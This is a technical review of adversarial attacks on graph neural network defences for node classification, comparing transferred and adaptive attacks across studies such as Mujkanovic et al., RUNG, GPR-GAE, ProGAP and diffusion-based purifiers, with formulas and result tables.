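They sorted the 49 defences in their survey into categories and took one from each, usually the most cited one with public code. They took two from unsupervised graph cleaning, Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN, because the two are popular and work on unrelated principles. They left out the "robust training" category, which includes adversarial training.

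The team tested each defence against global and local attacks, as both evasion and poisoning, on Cora ML and Citeseer. They repeated every experiment on five random splits of the nodes, with 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. For local attacks, each split had 120 targets, 20 from each of six groups ranging from nodes with one neighbour to nodes with 15 to 25. The local budget went up to 200% of the target's degree. A budget relative to degree suits local attacks because the number of changes needed to misclassify a node turned out to be roughly proportional to its degree.

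Many of the defences did badly with their developers' published settings. To avoid dismissing a defence for poorly chosen settings, the team retuned each one to withstand adaptive attacks better at the same clean accuracy. They also retuned the undefended GCN, since a defence might otherwise have beaten it only because of the tuning.

Their non-adaptive attacks were also somewhat stronger than usual. For the global tests, they ran several attacks on an ordinary GCN, more than most earlier papers had used, and at each budget transferred the one that damaged it most. For the local tests, they always transferred Nettack. The retuning and the stronger transfer attacks make it less likely that the 40% is an artefact of weak defences or a weak comparison.

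### From many attacks to one score

Mujkanovic and colleagues use the term "envelope" for the curve showing the lowest accuracy that any attack reached within each budget. The envelope never rises as the budget grows, because an attacker can always leave part of a larger budget unused. If an attack with a 2% budget lowers accuracy to 76%, and no attack with a 4% budget lowers it below 77%, the envelope stays at 76%.

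Curves are hard to compare by eye, so they also computed the area under each one. Local attacks eventually broke almost every target, which means that the plain area under the curve (AUC) measures how quickly this happened. For global attacks there is no natural place to stop, because accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows. They therefore stopped at the budget $b_0$ where the defence becomes no more accurate than an MLP. Beyond that point, the defender would do better to throw the graph away and classify nodes by their features alone. The relative area under the curve (RAUC) is

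$$\text{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db,$$

where $c(b)$ is the accuracy on the envelope at budget $b$ and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of the MLP. They then rescaled the result so that an MLP scores 0 and a model that is always right scores 1.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for an MLP with an accuracy of 65%:

| Edges changed | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
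|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% |
| 5% | 75% | 70% |
| 10% | 70% | 65% |
| 15% | 65% | below 65% |

Between budgets of 0% and 5%, the transfer curve is on average 15 points above the MLP, so the area between them is 15 × 5 = 75. The next two intervals add 37.5 and 12.5, for a total of 125. The adaptive curve reaches the MLP's accuracy at a budget of 10%, and its area is 62.5 + 12.5 = 75. A perfect model would be 35 points above the MLP over the whole range, an area of 525. Dividing by 525 gives scores of 0.24 for the transfer curve and 0.14 for the adaptive curve.

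The score falls by 40%, although the two accuracies differ by at most five points at every budget up to 10%. The relative fall is large because the defence was only 20 points better than the MLP to begin with.

RAUC also increases with accuracy on the clean graph, where the curve starts. This is deliberate, because a defence shouldn't get a high score by giving up accuracy that users need. The team also found that defences with higher clean accuracy were more robust, and contrasted this with image recognition, where more robust models are often less accurate. But clean accuracy is part of the robustness score, so the finding is weaker evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and robustness than it may seem.

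### What the 40% means

The 40% is an average over cases on Cora ML, with similar results on Citeseer. The fall was statistically significant at the 5% level in 85% of all cases.

The 40% figure can't serve as a correction factor for other papers. It comes from comparing two particular sets of attacks on particular defences, graphs and budgets, and another paper may have used a much weaker transfer attack or a defence that differs more from a GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe earlier estimates as 40% too optimistic, which is slightly loose. If a score falls by 40%, from 125 to 75, the old value was two-thirds higher than the new one. Even the new value may be too high, because a stronger attack could lower it further.

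The average also hides large differences between defences. The team published a matrix of RAUC scores showing how each model coped with the attacks built for every other model. The table takes two sets of scores from it, for Cora ML:

| Model | Poisoning: attack built for a GCN | Poisoning: attack built for this model | Evasion: attack built for a GCN | Evasion: attack built for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
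| Undefended GCN | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The seven defences' scores fall by roughly 43% on average in these global tests, but individual falls range from about 20% for GRAND under poisoning to more than 90% for SVD-GCN under evasion. Without SVD-GCN, the average fall is about 36%.

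Global poisoning lowered SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% with 2.5% of the edges changed, and global evasion lowered it to 9% with 5% changed. Random guessing among Cora ML's seven classes would be right about 14% of the time.

### Rankings, baselines and other graphs

The transfer test also ranks the defences in the wrong order, which matters more to anyone choosing between them than a constant overstatement of 40%, which would leave the order unchanged. GNNGuard has the best score in the table under poisoning and the second best under evasion when the attacks are built for a GCN. It does worse than the undefended GCN in both settings once the attacks are built for each model. Jaccard-GCN drops in much the same way.

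These two defences filter out edges between dissimilar nodes, and an attack on a GCN mostly adds such edges. Testing the defences with attacks transferred from a GCN therefore inflated these two defences' scores more than those of RGCN, which doesn't remove edges.

The most serious error that unadapted attacks can cause is to make a defence look useful when it is no better than having none. All seven defences score higher than the GCN under attacks built for the GCN, but only three do under evasion attacks built for each model, and RGCN's lead is just 0.01. Across both graphs, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN in global attacks, and that most of the others made little difference.

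GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage over the GCN in some settings. Under evasion on Cora ML, Soft-Median-GDC appears to beat the GCN by 0.19 when the attack is transferred, but its lead falls to 0.08 when attacks are built for each model. GRAND's lead falls from 0.15 to 0.02.

Results on one graph don't always carry over to another. GRAND was a good choice on Citeseer but less so on Cora ML, where local attacks were also harder to defend against. Most developers have designed and tested their defences on these two graphs, and the team left open whether robustness is even worse on other graphs.

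### A minimum test

Each row of the full matrix shows how one model scored against eight attacks, one built for that model and seven built for others. An attack built for another model did the most damage in only one of the 16 rows, that of the undefended GCN under poisoning. The GCN scored 0.12 against its own attack and 0.10 against the graphs built for Pro-GNN, so a direct attack didn't find the worst graph even for the simplest model.

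Under poisoning, the graphs built to attack Pro-GNN were unusually effective against other models too, lowering every model in the study to a score between 0.10 and 0.15. Under evasion, they were no more effective than those built to attack a GCN. The perturbations built to attack SVD-GCN transferred worst. They were highly effective against SVD-GCN but left every other model with a score of around 0.5, far higher than the average score under any other attack.

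Because borrowed attacks can be this strong, Mujkanovic and colleagues published their perturbed graphs as a "unit test", the programmer's term for a quick automatic check. Developers can run a new defence on the whole collection, and if even one graph removes the defence's advantage, they have shown that it isn't robust in the worst case without designing a new attack. *GPromptShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for graph prompt tuning, uses an adapted version of the test and gives its size as about 2,700 graphs, with budgets from 0% to 15%.

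The team stressed that passing this test does not replace an adaptive attack. Suppose SVD-GCN were new and were tested on the collection without the graphs made to attack it. No other model's attack lowers its score below 0.14 under poisoning or 0.25 under evasion. The GCN's lowest scores are 0.10 and 0.21, so SVD-GCN would look slightly more robust than no defence. Its true score is at most 0.02, but few attacks on other models use the links to well-connected nodes that break it.

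### A later comparison

In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (NeurIPS 2024), Hou, Feng and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with additional defences. They used the same two graphs and the same split into training, validation and test nodes, and closely followed the earlier attack method, so their study is a useful check on the results but not a fully independent one.

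In a first round of local evasion attacks, only SoftMedian, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN clearly beat an undefended GCN. SoftMedian is the averaging method behind Soft-Median-GDC. The other two derive their layers from an optimisation problem that limits the influence of very different neighbours. The result for ElasticGNN is less certain, because Hou and colleagues did not know how to attack it adaptively and used the perturbed graphs from 2022 instead.

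SoftMedian, TWIRLS and the undefended GCN all fell below an MLP, which ignores the graph's edges, as the attack budget grew. On Cora ML, the MLP classified 72.6% of the target nodes correctly. With a budget of half the target's degree, SoftMedian classified 62.7% correctly and TWIRLS 60.7%. With a budget equal to the target's degree, they fell to 46.7% and 36.0%, while the GCN fell to 2.7%. Both defences clearly helped, but a defender who expected such an attack would still have been better off using the MLP.

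The full results include several defences missing from the first round, and some also did far better than the GCN. The purifier GARNET, for example, reached 42.7% at the same budget. The paper describes a single attack procedure for all models, with no adjustment for GARNET's low-rank step, so this score may partly reflect gradients that the attack couldn't use.

Hou and colleagues also ran transferred and adaptive global evasion attacks on the same models. These are the accuracies on Cora ML:

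| Model | Clean graph | Transfer attack, 20% of edges | Adaptive attack, 20% of edges | Adaptive attack, 40% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Undefended GCN | 85.0% | 62.1% | 60.9% | 48.4% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 83.7% | 68.4% | 60.0% | 49.1% |
| Pro-GNN | 85.6% | 64.8% | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| GNNGuard | 83.1% | 74.8% | 63.1% | 51.0% |
| GRAND | 86.1% | 70.0% | 61.6% | 51.9% |
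| SoftMedian | 85.0% | 73.0% | 69.5% | 58.1% |
| TWIRLS | 84.2% | 76.8% | 66.9% | 58.7% |
| RUNG | 84.6% | 81.3% | 71.8% | 65.1% |

The errors found in 2022 appear here too. Under the transfer attack with a 20% budget, GNNGuard is 12.7 points more accurate than the GCN and slightly more accurate than SoftMedian. Under the adaptive attack, it is only 2.2 points more accurate than the GCN and well behind SoftMedian. Jaccard-GCN goes from 6.3 points above the GCN to slightly below it. The adaptive attack hardly changes the GCN's own accuracy, because the transfer attack was already built for a GCN.

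RUNG, the last model in the table, is the team's own defence. It is the most accurate graph-based model in the table under both attacks, but it also loses much of its apparent robustness when the attack is adapted. With 20% of the edges changed, it beats the MLP by 16.3 points under the transfer attack and by 6.8 under the adaptive one. With 40% changed, RUNG and the MLP are level.

RUNG's advantage was greatest under local attacks. When the attacker could make twice as many changes as the target had neighbours, RUNG classified 69.3% of the targets correctly, compared with 12.0% for TWIRLS, 8.7% for SoftMedian and none for the GCN. RUNG was still slightly less accurate than the MLP, although the difference was smaller than the variation between splits.

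On Citeseer, the graph improves clean accuracy less, so a defence has less to protect. The GCN was 74.8% accurate on the clean graph and the MLP 67.7%. Changing 5% of the edges lowered the GCN's accuracy to 66.1%, below the MLP's. RUNG withstood larger attacks, but it was level with the MLP at a 20% budget and 2.4 points below it at 40%.

### Why robust averages give way

SoftMedian, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN look quite different but produced similar results. Hou and colleagues explain this by showing that all three approximately solve the same problem. Each chooses a description $f_i$ for every node so as to minimise

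$$\sum_{(i,j)} \rho\!\left(\left\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|\right) + \lambda \sum_i \big\|f_i - f_i^{(0)}\big\|^2 .$$

The first sum runs over all edges and penalises differences between neighbours. The second keeps each node close to $f_i^{(0)}$, the description computed from its own features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The penalty $\rho$ decides how strongly an edge pulls its two nodes together when their descriptions differ by $y$:

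| Model | Penalty $\rho(y)$ | Pull of the edge, $\rho'(y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | $y^2$ | $2y$ |
| SoftMedian, TWIRLS, ElasticGNN (roughly) | $y$ | $1$ |
| RUNG | $y - y^2/(2\gamma)$ up to $y = \gamma$, then constant | $1 - y/\gamma$ up to $y = \gamma$, then $0$ |

In a GCN, a false neighbour pulls harder the more it differs from the target, so attackers choose very different nodes. In the three robust models, the pull is the same however large the difference. This limits the damage from one false edge, but every further false edge adds the same pull, and the node's description drifts steadily away from its true value, a systematic shift called estimation bias. In RUNG, the pull weakens as the difference grows and vanishes at the threshold $\gamma$, so edges between very different nodes have no effect.

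A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a node has five true neighbours with the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and an attacker adds neighbours with the value 8. Ignoring the node's own features, the three penalties give these estimates of the neighbourhood's centre, which should be 0:

| False neighbours | $y^2$ (the mean) | $y$ (the median) | RUNG's penalty, $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
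| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 1 | 0 |

Each false neighbour moves the median, though less than it moves the mean. RUNG's estimate does not move because the false neighbours are more than 3 away. But in a simulation by Hou and colleagues, RUNG's estimator settled at the centre of the false points once they outnumbered the true ones.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from a version of RUNG that uses the other three models' penalty, $y$, but is otherwise identical to the original. Under global attacks on Cora ML with a 5% budget, the two versions were about equally accurate (78.4% and 78.9%). At 40%, the version with the simpler penalty was 5.3 points behind. Under local attacks with a budget of twice each target's degree, it classified 14.0% of the targets correctly, compared with 69.3% for the original. As the explanation predicts, the gap widens as false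 edges accumulate.

The team also measured how far attacks shifted the nodes' descriptions. The shift grew with the attack budget for models with the simpler penalty and stayed close to zero for RUNG. Attackers who adapted to RUNG mostly added edges between nodes with similar descriptions, much as they had against GNNGuard. Those edges do less harm, but they still lowered RUNG's accuracy.

The penalty accounts for only part of RUNG's success. Adding the same penalty to an ordinary GCN gave an accuracy of only 64.3% at a 20% budget, compared with 71.8% for RUNG and 60.9% for the undefended GCN. RUNG computes a description of each node with an MLP, then averages over neighbours in ten steps with no learned weights in between. A GCN applies learned weights between its rounds of averaging, which blurs the differences between nodes, so an edge that looks suspicious in the first layer may look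 harmless in the second. GNNGuard and other filters built into a GCN probably have the same problem.

Separating the MLP from the averaging isn't enough by itself to make a model robust. APPNP, an undefended model with this structure, reached 60.3% at the same budget, about the same as the GCN. A defence needs an undefended baseline of the same design, because a GCN is the wrong reference point for a model built differently.

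RUNG's results also hold on a much larger graph, the citation network of about 169,000 papers. Hou and colleagues attacked this graph with PR-BCD, the memory-saving form of PGD. With 10% of the edges changed, RUNG was 61.2% accurate, SoftMedian 50.1% and the GCN 41.8%.

These numbers are best treated as provisional. RUNG's own developers produced them, and their adaptive tests relied on PGD, whereas the 2022 study took the strongest of several attacks at each budget. RUNG also drops an edge once the difference reaches $\gamma$, which hides gradients from the attacker as GNNGuard's threshold does. The description of the attack on RUNG includes no step to restore those gradients.

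A defender may also choose the wrong threshold. A small $\gamma$ removes more false edges but also more real ones, which can lower accuracy on a clean graph. The published results use $\gamma = 3$ throughout. With $\gamma$ near 0.5, RUNG's accuracy on Cora stayed above 70% even at budgets of 50% and 60%, but a defender would have to expect so large an attack to choose that value.

### The same pattern in newer models

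More recent work has extended adaptive testing to graph foundation models, which are trained once and reused on many graphs. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) tests four defences for these models against an adaptive attacker. It uses different models and attacks from the 2022 study, so it is not a replication, but some of the defences failed in similar ways.

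One defence added random noise to smooth out the effect of an attack. An attacker who averaged over the noise cancelled most of the benefit. In models that convert each node into one of a fixed set of tokens, the noise changed some of the tokens, so the defence did harm even against a non-adaptive attacker. SVD-GCN's low-rank purification was unusable with one of the models because that model already applies the same decomposition to the graph when preparing its input.

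Another defence made the model resistant to single-token changes. The adaptive attacker switched to attacking a different part of the model and succeeded more often than against the undefended model.

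## Have newer purifiers been tested against attackers who know them?

Most have not. GPR-GAE, DiffSP, GDDM and ProGAP, four purifiers from 2025 and 2026, all beat older defences in their developers' own tests. But only GPR-GAE's developers clearly optimised an attack against the purifier and the classifier together. ProGAP's developers report an adaptive test but don't specify what they optimised the attack against. The evidence for DiffSP and GDDM comes from attacks that don't seem to account for the purifier.

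### How GPR-GAE cleans a graph

GPR-GAE, Lee and Park's purifier, is a separate network that learns to recover a graph's original edges. It estimates the probability that each edge is genuine and uses these estimates as the new edge weights.

To score an edge, the purifier first describes every node in eight ways:

$$H_k = \sum_{m=0}^{k} \gamma_{k,m}\, \tilde A^m H^{(0)}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, 7 .$$

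Here $H^{(0)}$ is a learned transformation of the node features, and $\tilde A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix without links from nodes to themselves. The learned weight $\gamma_{k,m}$ for nodes $m$ steps away can be negative, so one description might subtract a node's own features and emphasise nodes two steps away. A small network then computes the score from all the descriptions of the edge's two endpoints.

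Lee and Park keep the eight descriptions separate because ordinary averaging helps the attacker. If a false edge joins two unrelated papers, each round of averaging makes their descriptions more alike, so the edge starts to look plausible. When Lee and Park replaced their filters with a two-layer GCN, the purifier did much worse on attacked graphs.

Lee and Park train their purifier without using any attack. In each round, they add 1.5 random false edges for every real one, hide 20% of all edges, and give the rest random weights. The purifier learns to score real edges high and false ones low. This avoids fitting it to one attack. However, random edges mostly join papers with little in common, and an attacker who knows the purifier can look for false edges that resemble real ones.

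When the purifier is in use, it repeats the scoring several times:

$$A^{(t+1)} = A^{(t)} + \alpha\big(f(A^{(t)}) - A^{(t)}\big).$$

The function $f$ returns the table of scores, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Lee and Park use $\alpha = 1$ and stop after five steps, or earlier if the graph has almost stopped changing. The classifier receives the final fractional weights without rounding. The purifier scores only the edges it receives, so it can weaken a false edge but can't restore a deleted one.

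### The attack on GPR-GAE

No step of this process applies a threshold to edges, so an attacker can differentiate through it. Lee and Park attacked the purifier and classifier with PR-BCD, assuming an attacker who knows the architecture and parameters of both. They note that computing the gradient requires storing the purifier's internal description of every edge, including the candidate edges in the current block. The gradient therefore passed through the purifier, though they don't state that it passed through all five steps.

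They also tuned the attack. At the largest budget, they tried eight loss functions and three block sizes on GPR-GAE and on an adversarially trained model (a classifier trained on graphs that an attack has altered), which represented the other defences. The plain margin loss worked best against GPR-GAE and the tanh margin against the others, so they used each where it worked best. If they had used only the tanh margin, GPR-GAE would have looked stronger than it was.

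These are the accuracies on Cora. GPRGNN is a classifier that learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance.

| Model | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 79.4% | 60.1% | 46.9% | 29.3% |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4% | 75.6% | 69.7% | 61.3% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 77.4% | 67.3% | 60.0% | 48.2% |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5% | 68.0% | 61.1% | 48.5% |
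| GPRGNN with GPR-GAE | 81.6% | 77.0% | 70.6% | 64.2% |

At the largest budget, GPR-GAE beats adversarial training by 15.7 points with the same type of classifier, and it barely lowers clean accuracy. Part of the lead may come from the choice of training budget, since adversarial training used only attacks with a budget of 0.2.

Lee and Park set their budget relative to the links of the test nodes, which make up a tenth of the graph, so on Cora a budget of 0.5 allows roughly 264 changes, or 5% of all edges, concentrated on about 271 nodes. The figures are therefore not comparable with the global budgets in earlier studies. The comparison also lacks an MLP, so it is unclear whether 64.2% is better than a model would do by ignoring the edges.

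A more technical reason for caution is that with $\alpha = 1$, the update rule reduces to $A^{(t+1)} = f(A^{(t)})$, so an edge's new weight is its score. That score depends on the descriptions of the edge's two endpoints, and the old weight affects it only by slightly changing those descriptions.

This could mislead PR-BCD, which searches with fractional edges. Suppose the purifier would give a certain false edge a score of about 0.3:

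| Weight chosen by the attacker | Weight after purification |
|---|---|
| 0 (edge absent) | 0 |
| 0.001 | about 0.3 |
| 1 | about 0.3 |

Adding the edge has nearly all its effect when the edge goes from absent to barely present, where there is no useful gradient. From a weight of 0.001 upwards, the attacker sees only the indirect effect. If the attack followed the published rule exactly, it may have missed edges that were much more harmful. To fix this, the attacker could multiply each score by the fractional weight they give the edge during the search, then restore the original rule for the final test. Lee and Park's code may already do something like this, but they don't mention it in their description of the attack.

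Results for the local version of PR-BCD, which also limits the changes around each node, give another reason to suspect that the attack was weak. With GPR-GAE and a GPRGNN classifier, accuracy fell only from 77.4% to 75.6% when the budget for changes rose fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5.

Lee and Park could not run ordinary PGD against GPR-GAE even on Citeseer, because it needs too much memory. The graph has about 2.2 million pairs of nodes, and the purifier describes each pair in both directions with 512 numbers. At four bytes per number, that takes about 9 GB for every purification step, and the inputs to these descriptions take several times more. For the same reason, they used only transferred attacks on the citation network of about 169,000 papers. They suggest that the memory requirement could count as an advantage of their defence. It does make the attack harder to run, but attackers can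 recompute intermediate results instead of storing them, which takes more time and much less memory.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Lee and Park also prove that the repeated purification settles down. The proof assumes that the purifier brings any two graphs near the clean one closer together:

$$\|f(G_1) - f(G_2)\| \le L\,\|G_1 - G_2\| \quad \text{with } L < 1 .$$

A function with this property is called a contraction. Applying it repeatedly leads to a single graph $G^*$ that the purifier leaves unchanged, and each step multiplies the distance to $G^*$ by at most $L$.

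The theorem guarantees a stable graph, but that graph may not be the clean one. It can't be if the attacker has deleted edges, because the purifier never restores them. The theorem also assumes that $L$ is below 1, which depends on how well training has worked.

To check the assumption, Lee and Park took 100 pairs of graphs with randomly added edges, applied one purification step to each graph, and divided the distance between the graphs in each pair after the step by the distance before it. The largest ratio was 0.40 on Cora, and no dataset exceeded 0.46. For graphs that differ only in added edges, this ratio is roughly the weight that the added edges keep. The test therefore confirms that the purifier weakens random false edges, as it was trained to do. It doesn't cover edges that an attacker has chosen because the purifier lets them through.

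The attack results suggest that the assumption fails for those edges. If the ratio of 0.40 held between the clean and attacked test graphs, five steps would shrink the difference between them to $0.40^5$, or about 1% of its original size, and the classifier would receive nearly the same graph with or without the attack. But accuracy fell from 81.6% to 64.2%, so many of the attacker's edges must have kept far more weight than random ones do.

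### Rivals that faced only transferred attacks

Lee and Park treated other purifiers more leniently than their own. They computed PR-BCD perturbations on an undefended GCN and transferred them to Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and GOOD-AT, a purifier from 2024. GPR-GAE faced the same transferred graphs in this comparison. These are the accuracies at a budget of 0.5:

| Model | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | PubMed, clean | PubMed, attacked |
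|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 71.5% | 25.3% | 75.1% | 24.1% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 69.8% | 40.6% | 74.3% | 36.0% |
| SVD-GCN | 66.7% | 46.7% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| GOOD-AT | 68.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% | 68.9% |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 71.2% | 66.4% | 75.1% | 72.0% |

SVD-GCN beats the undefended GCN by 37 points on PubMed, but it did far worse than the GCN under the direct attacks of 2022. GPR-GAE's own results are also much better here than under a direct attack. With a GCN classifier, it loses 4.8 points on Citeseer and 3.1 on PubMed, compared with 18.1 on Cora when the attack takes the purifier into account. The comparison is rough because the graphs differ, but the ranking in this table is weak evidence of which purifier would do best against an informed attacker.

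Lee and Park say they used transferred attacks because the three rival defences make discrete decisions, which block direct gradients, so each would need its own attack. That is true, but such attacks already existed. Three years earlier, Mujkanovic and colleagues, whose study Lee and Park cite, had broken Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN and published the perturbed graphs. GOOD-AT's developers had also designed adaptive attacks on their own defence.

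GOOD-AT is a direct forerunner of the newer learned purifiers. It runs PGD many times against an ordinary GCN, then trains 20 small networks to distinguish the edges PGD added from genuine ones. Each network takes as input the features of an edge's two endpoints and the GCN's class scores for them. The defence deletes any edge that at least one of the 20 networks flags as suspicious.

This rule makes attacks harder, because each false edge has to get past all 20 detectors, but it also increases the risk of deleting real edges. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of real edges, independently of the others, the 20 together would delete 18%. In practice their mistakes probably overlap, but GOOD-AT still loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy on Citeseer. An attacker could replace each yes-or-no decision with a smooth curve during the search, as for any other threshold. The detectors were also trained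 on attacks against an undefended GCN, and an adaptive attack may look different.

### ProGAP's adaptive test

ProGAP, the purifier introduced in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, also learns from PGD attacks. It trains an edge detector on one large graph, such as PubMed or a network of products, and reuses it on others without retraining. The detector combines a score from a GCN, which depends on the surrounding graph, with the cosine similarity between the features of the edge's two nodes.

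ProGAP adapts the detector to a new graph by learning two "prompts", lists of numbers that it adds to the features of vulnerable nodes. One prompt is for nodes in areas where many nodes have few neighbours, and the other is for nodes in areas where many nodes differ from their neighbours. The detector then rescores all edges, and the purifier deletes those that score below a threshold. Training adjusts the prompts and the classifier together.

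The developers define a demanding attacker, one with complete access to the detector, the prompts and the classifier, who looks for edges that get past the purifier and do as much harm as possible afterwards. But they describe the experiment itself as using attacks "targeting classical defenses". They call the attack Greedy-Grad-Descent and cite the 2022 study by Mujkanovic and colleagues. They don't explain which model supplied the gradients, how the attack dealt with ProGAP's threshold, or how many edges it could change. These are the results for evasion:

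| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Cora ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 59.0% | 45.4% | 64.8% | 82.4% |
| SVD-GCN | 56.8% | 45.7% | 65.8% | 79.0% |
| GNNGuard | 61.5% | 48.0% | 66.5% | out of memory |
| GRAND | 51.7% | 47.1% | 27.8% | 81.1% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 63.2% | 52.9% | 61.2% | out of memory |
| ProGAP | 71.5% | 66.0% | 73.9% | 84.0% |

ProGAP has the highest accuracy on all four graphs. On PubMed, however, the attack barely lowered any model's accuracy. Even the undefended GCN only fell from 84.0% on the clean graph to 82.4% under attack, so the PubMed result doesn't show that ProGAP's 84.0% is due to the purifier.

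Judging by SVD-GCN's results, the defences in the table probably faced perturbations made for some other model. SVD-GCN scored 65.8% on Cora ML, slightly more than the undefended GCN. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked SVD-GCN directly on a graph of the same name, changing 5% of the edges lowered its accuracy to 9%. A tiny attack budget can't explain the higher score in the ProGAP test, because the GCN lost 19 points there. Even allowing for differences in data and settings, an attack adapted to SVD-GCN should have left it far behind the GCN.

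The poisoning results are also oddly close to the evasion results in most rows, which would make sense if both experiments used the same perturbed graphs. GRAND scores 27.8% on Cora ML in both, with almost no variation between runs, as if it had given every node the same label. That looks more like a training failure than the effect of an attack.

As described, the experiment on ProGAP shows only that the purifier withstands some perturbations that considerably lower a GCN's accuracy on three graphs. This doesn't support its developers' conclusion that it remains effective even when attackers have complete information about it.

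A real test would have to get a gradient through the detector's threshold and account for how an edge's score depends on other edges. It should also include attempts to manipulate the prompts. ProGAP assigns these according to the number of neighbours and their similarity, so an attacker might add edges that stop a vulnerable node from receiving one. That could matter a lot, since accuracy on Cora under a transferred attack fell from 76.9% to 69.9% when the developers removed the similarity prompt.

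The adaptive comparison also omits GPR-GAE, the most relevant baseline. ProGAP's main comparison, which uses transferred poisoning attacks, includes GPR-GAE, but its scores are strangely low. It reaches 66.1% on the clean Cora graph, whereas Lee and Park measured 79.4% with a GCN classifier, and it stays near 66% however many edges the attack changes. Lee and Park designed GPR-GAE for evasion, in which the purifier can train on a clean graph. The move from evasion to poisoning may explain some problems under attack, but not the low accuracy on clean data. The two teams may have used different splits or settings, so this comparison is weak evidence that ProGAP is the better purifier.

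### Purifying graphs by diffusion

Diffusion models generate data by removing noise step by step. During training, random noise gradually destroys clean examples, and a network learns to undo each step. A purifier can add noise to an attacked graph to try to mask the attacker's changes, then use such a network to remove the noise.

DiffSP, described by Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification*, adds more noise where it suspects an attack. To find suspicious nodes, it uses a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality. For node $i$, let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the distances to its $k$ nearest neighbours, measured between the classifier's internal descriptions of the nodes. The score is

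$$\Gamma_i = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

A node with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 scores 1.4, while one with neighbours at distances 3, 3.5 and 4 scores 7.1. A high score means that the node has no close neighbours, and Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that an attack has moved it away from its natural position. The product of two nodes' scores determines how long the edge between them is noised and denoised. A further term steers the result towards the graph the defender received, because a diffusion model on its own might produce a plausible but quite different graph.

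Luo and colleagues tested DiffSP with nine evasion attacks, including PR-BCD and Nettack. Under PR-BCD on Cora, DiffSP scored 75.1%, compared with 55.6% for an undefended GCN. But their formula for the attacker's goal is to maximise the classifier's misclassifications, and it doesn't include the purifier. An attack that follows this formula is designed without considering the purifier, so it is a transfer attack when used against DiffSP.

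Their weakest results suggest what an adaptive attacker might exploit. They found DiffSP less effective against two crude attacks, one that changes edges at random and one called DICE, which deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. On Photo, a network of products, it did slightly worse than having no defence:

| Attack on Photo | Undefended GCN | DiffSP |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | 84.6% | 83.5% |
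| Random | 85.4% | 84.6% |

Luo and colleagues explain that many of the edges these attacks add look plausible, so DiffSP struggles to tell them from real ones. Random changes do little harm, but an informed attacker would look for edges that are both plausible and harmful.

Such an attack seems feasible on small graphs. Luo and colleagues tried at most 12 diffusion steps on Cora, so the gradient would not pass through a very long chain. The attacker would need to average over the purifier's random choices and replace edge sampling with a smooth substitute. The attacker could also leave the steering term out of the search and restore it for the final test, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did with part of Pro-GNN.

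*Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents GDDM, whose noise only removes edges, so its network learns to regrow a graph from nothing. The network uses the number of neighbours each node should have and the part of the graph it has already regrown. After each step, GDDM discards every edge that was not in the attacked graph. Without this check, accuracy on Cora was 32.5% regardless of how many edges the attack had changed.

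GDDM uses node features only at the end, when it ranks the remaining edges by how much their endpoints differ. It deletes the edges with the most dissimilar endpoints if at least one endpoint has few neighbours. He and colleagues included the neighbour condition after plotting the edges added by GraD, an improved version of Metattack, and seeing that they often joined nodes with few neighbours. They then tested the defence with GraD, so this is another filter fitted partly to the attack used to evaluate it. An attacker who knew the rule could avoid it by joining nodes with enough neighbours.

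Their other attack was Nettack, with one to five changes for each target. Here GDDM has an unusual advantage. It first removes all edges of the attacked nodes and regrows only those, so it has to know which nodes the attacker chose. He and colleagues also measured its accuracy without this information. These are the results after five changes per target:

| Graph | Undefended GCN | GDDM, targets unknown | GDDM, targets known |
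|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 57.6% | 62.1% | 78.7% |
| Citeseer | 43.3% | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| PubMed | 65.8% | 77.4% | 86.9% |

On Cora, most of the improvement depends on knowing the targets, which a defender rarely does, but on Citeseer knowing them makes little difference. Nettack and GraD don't take GDDM into account, so even the middle column gives results against an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

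### What happened to diffusion purifiers for images

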